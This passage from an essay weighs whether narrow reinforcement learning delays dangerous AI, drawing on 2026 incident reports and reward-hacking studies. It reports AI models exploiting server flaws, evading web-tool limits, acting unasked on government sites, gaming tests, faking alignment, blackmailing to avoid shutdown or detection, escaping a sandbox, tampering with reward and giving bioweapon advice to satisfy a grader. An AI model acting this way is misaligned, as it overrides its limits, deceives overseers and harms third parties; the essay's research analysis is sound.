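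In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed smaller incidents from its own tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

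In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, inexpensive models, sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic says the incidents of these four kinds had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions.

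These cases show that a system can do unrequested harm long before it is as generally competent as an employee. Haiku 4.5 was far from the most capable model of its time, and it needed only a web form and a poor understanding of what its task allowed. But by Anthropic's account, the models behind the intrusions were each pursuing a small task that someone had set. A sceptic can fairly reply that breaking into a computer is only one stage of a takeover, and that turning access into lasting control takes the broad skills that narrow RL fails to teach.

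That reply works less well for catastrophes that don't require lasting control. An agent that damaged hospital or electricity systems while pursuing some narrow goal would need very little skill beyond intrusion. Rare behaviour also matters more as use grows. If agents ran a million sessions a day with access to real systems, and one session in 100,000 went badly wrong, that would be ten cases a day. Narrow RL could plausibly delay an AI takeover by years while barely delaying this kind of harm.

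### Skills from pre-training, willingness from RL

Another objection is that a model may not need RL to become broadly competent. Pre-training text contains many descriptions of how people deceive, bargain, hide money and blackmail one another. If a model has absorbed enough of this, RL only has to make it pursue goals persistently and without scruple. The weak transfer of skill between ALFWorld and WebShop would then matter less than whether that disposition carries over from the tasks used in RL to other tasks.

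In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack on programming tasks, earning reward without doing the assigned task, went on to misbehave elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes the experiment, which began with pre-training, continued with RL on coding tasks, and ended with tests unrelated to code. The model learned about the available cheats from its instructions in one version and from specially written documents in another.

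Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, summarize how the Anthropic models afterwards pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They took 103 programming problems and made the test cases wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Its instructions hinted at both tricks. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost 100% of the time after 24 training steps.

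The researchers then put the model in situations unlike its training. In one, it learns from emails that its employer is about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent the installation. In another, it assists a trading firm and can gain influence by framing a human manager for breaking securities rules. An automated auditor also tried to provoke misbehaviour in 101 further scenarios. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

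A short course of RL on about a hundred programming problems changed how a model treated its colleagues. This transfer was much wider than any transfer of skills seen in the experiments with agents. One possible reason is that the change requires little information, which is the quantity that matters in Ord's estimate. The base model can already predict how an unscrupulous person behaves, so a few bits may be enough to make it act like one, while learning to run a laboratory or a shop would take many more.

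Another of Jose and Stastny's results fits this explanation. They used a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere only about as much as models that never cheated. One or two sentences of context were apparently enough to change what the model learned from the same kind of practice.

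But developers can't yet rely on such fixes. Jose and Stastny also tried preparing a model before RL by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate, but after RL it behaved worse than models without the preparation, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. Another group, whose results they discuss, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models it tested.

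In a larger test in 2026, Anthropic trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could have. The trained model was strongly motivated to score highly and willing to do harm for the sake of a task. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the isolated system meant to contain it) and attacked the infrastructure of its developer and of other companies. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less.

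Other experiments show how easily cheating can start and spread. According to *Countdown-Code*, a model can learn reward hacking from supervised training when only 1% of the examples contain it, and RL then amplifies it and spreads it to other domains. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that were trained on low-stakes cheating and then found new ways to cheat in new environments.

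Models that learn to cheat in training don't always go on to misbehave more widely. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports on two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, trained on a large and deliberately varied set of hackable coding environments. Both cheated reliably, and GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first, but neither became egregiously misaligned. Differences in the models, instructions, training or tests could explain why outcomes vary, and nobody can yet predict from the training set-up whether cheating will lead to something worse.

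A sceptic can also reply that willingness to do harm is different from the ability to do it. In Anthropic's tests, another language model simulated the computer systems, so the results show what the trained model would attempt but are little evidence of what it could achieve. Nothing suggests that Llama became better at blackmail. This is a good reply as long as base models lack the necessary skills. But OpenAI's base models seem to have improved much faster since early 2026, and that improvement doesn't depend on RL becoming general.

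### A later arrival could be more sudden

If RL is narrow because researchers are missing a method, AI companies will keep building data centres while researchers look for it. Suppose available computing power grows fourfold a year and the search takes three years. The new method would start with 4³ = 64 times as much computing power as it would have had today. A company could use that power to train a larger system, to run 64 times as many copies, or some of both. Dangerous systems would arrive three years later, but people might have much less time between the first sign of them and their widespread use.

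Progress of this kind has happened before in one small domain, the game of Go. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, starting with an untrained network. The network guided a search through possible moves, and the search found better moves than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, which improved the next search, and repeated this after every 25,000 games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none.

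After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Its network had learned to choose good moves that it once needed search to find, so even without any search it played at a professional level, with a rating of 3,055.

Ord suggests that a similar loop might work for language models. A developer would let a model reason at length, train it to give equally good answers without the reasoning, and then repeat the process with the improved model. He stresses that this may fail. The gains could level off quickly, or appear only in fields such as mathematics and coding. But if the loop worked, a company could make its internal models far more capable without outsiders knowing, and Ord warns of "a more abrupt shock to the world" when it released them.

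The shock would be smaller if the new model needed more compute to run, because the company could run fewer copies. The chips that train a model can afterwards run millions of copies of it, according to an estimate by Amodei that Ord cites. If the new model needed 100 times as much inference compute to reach the same performance, the company could run only 1% as many. However, in the example above, computing power grew 64-fold during the wait. The company could therefore run 64% as many copies as it could have run three years earlier of a model that didn't need the extra compute, so the delay would have removed most of the protection.

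How suddenly generality arrives also depends on what is delaying it. If the obstacle is a missing idea, such as a way to learn efficiently from a single project, existing computing power can multiply the idea's effect as soon as someone finds it. If the obstacle is that models need real experience of lawsuits and elections, progress should stay gradual, because extra chips won't make courts and voters move faster. A sceptic who wants to argue that the transition will be safer as well as later needs the second explanation. Many of the remedies companies are pursuing, including self-distillation and practice in simulators, are based on something closer to the first.

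### Whether anyone uses the time

Extra years reduce risk only if people use them well. Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. He is quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* as saying that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". On that view, five years of hard work on safety would reduce risk far more than ten years in which companies concentrated on selling products.

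There is some reason to think that safety work on current models helps. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures, but that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes of more capable models. If so, slower growth in capability would give safety research a chance to catch up.

Anthropic's account of its own training shows that developers can use time to find and correct problems, but that producing environments too quickly can use up that time. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had learned in environments that did. It had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. By spring, Anthropic was producing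 environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

The month was clearly well spent, but the reason Anthropic needed it complicates the argument from narrowness. A company that can't rely on skills transferring between tasks has to build more training environments, and each one might reward cheating by mistake. Anthropic says that defective environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, and that some still get past review, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. So narrow RL could slow the growth of general competence while making the resulting systems less trustworthy.

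This effect may be modest, because one flawed environment in a large mix should do less damage than 80 flawed ones together. Better automatic checks could also reduce it. But companies will have to spend time checking the extra environments, which reduces any extra time that narrowness gives for safety.

### What kind of system arrives

The reason for a delay also affects what kind of system people will eventually have to control. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, discussed this in a December 2022 post, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. He recalls that a few years earlier, the most likely path to AGI seemed to be training RL agents from scratch in many games and simulated worlds. Such agents would learn to maximize simple scores, such as survival or winning, and would know little about human values. Developers would have had to do a lot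 of work before they could express what they wanted.

Language models changed that, because they learn about people from text before anyone trains them to pursue a goal. A developer can describe a request in ordinary words, and the model has some idea of what a reasonable person would mean by it. By this argument, getting most of a system's competence from pre-training and little from RL is good for safety, whether or not it delays dangerous AI.

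Heavy use of RL could therefore undo the advantage. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI announced o1, argues that a model trained only to imitate human text has little pressure to exceed human ability and no reason to plan deceptions. Such a model also reasons in words that people can read. RL that adds new capabilities rewards planning and results, regardless of how the model gets those results. The written reasoning may then stop reflecting how the model reaches its answer, and human ability is no longer a natural stopping point. The post does not object to RL from human feedback that only makes a model more helpful.

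Leike took this worry seriously. In *Alignment is not solved*, written in January 2026 when he was at Anthropic, he looks back at the first models trained with a lot of RL. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, o1 deceived people in evaluations, and o3 often lied. Most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. In 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he now says "didn't age well".

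Leike changed his mind because the companies used still more RL and the models became better behaved. His main measure is automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to draw a model into misconduct and another AI judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the Claude 4 models released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 improved further. Simple fixes worked surprisingly well, and a modest amount of extra training data cut one group of problems, including blackmail, to essentially zero. Models may behave better when they notice they are being tested, but his best guess was that this explained only a small part of the improvement.

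The incidents of 2026 complicate his assessment but don't refute it. Anthropic's fixes seem to have removed the behaviour they targeted, but they didn't prevent reckless behaviour by Mythos 5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity exercises. This suggests that developers can correct the bad behaviour they know about in current models, but that RL keeps producing other kinds. Leike himself says the hard problem remains unsolved. His methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model does, so they will work less well when models act in ways people can't follow.

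Leike's plan is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then have it work on the harder problem. Under this plan, the narrowness of RL could hurt safety more than it helps. Leike reports little progress in 2025 on supervising "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear measure of success. If models mainly learn from RL what a program can check, AI may speed up the measurable work of making models more capable but help much less with the judgment that safety research needs.

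Leike answers that researchers have already made much of alignment measurable, for example by scoring models with automated audits, and that they spend only a small part of their time on decisions based on taste. A reader's reply to the post points out that researchers make such judgments throughout their work, including when they organize code and choose which results to plot. Closely related models would also tend to make the same mistakes, with no independent group to notice them. This is a serious problem because checking every small decision would take up most of the time the automation saved.

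Safety research may also suffer if the missing method is very different from today's language models. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees with those who expect powerful AI to consist of RL agents more like MuZero than a chatbot, but he says nobody knows how to make such agents care about people. If he is right, a delay would end with the kind of system that Leike was glad to have avoided, and techniques that rely on a model's knowledge of human language and values might not carry over. Ten years to prepare for such a system could be less useful to safety researchers than five years to prepare for a more capable version of a language model they already understand.

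### Governance when capability depends on inference

Developers can also respond to weak RL by letting models think for longer, which changes what governments can control. Several laws identify powerful AI by the compute used in training. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a California law uses 10²⁶, together with a company's revenue. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. Someone could do this for a few important tasks without paying for it on every request.

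Ord doesn't recommend abandoning these thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still use a lot of compute. He suggests adding tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

Heavy inference also changes who can misuse a model. Stealing a model's weights would be less attractive to anyone who wanted to offer a rival service, because they would still have to pay to run the model. But a group seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions, and could afford to spend heavily on each. Large training runs benefit from having the chips in one place, but companies can spread inference across many smaller data centres. If they did, governments would learn less from watching the biggest sites, and export controls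 on chips would probably be less effective.

Expensive inference gives more time in one respect. Ord points out that the first AI systems to match people at some kind of work might cost more than the people do. Policymakers could then see demonstrations of these systems, and safety researchers could study them, before they changed the economy. The time might be short, though. If a system at first cost 100 times as much as the people, and its price fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, it would become competitive in two to three years. A company or government that wanted one such system for AI research or cyberattacks might not wait for the price to fall.

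Oversight is harder if companies use the extra inference to train better models and keep them internal. That compute counts towards the EU's threshold, but the obligations begin only when a company puts the model on the European market. Outsiders might not know whether progress was speeding up, or whether they needed emergency measures. Ord therefore sees great value in requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term. He also sees a case for regulating companies as a whole instead of individual models. Such rules would matter most for a system that its developer kept off the market to use for AI research.
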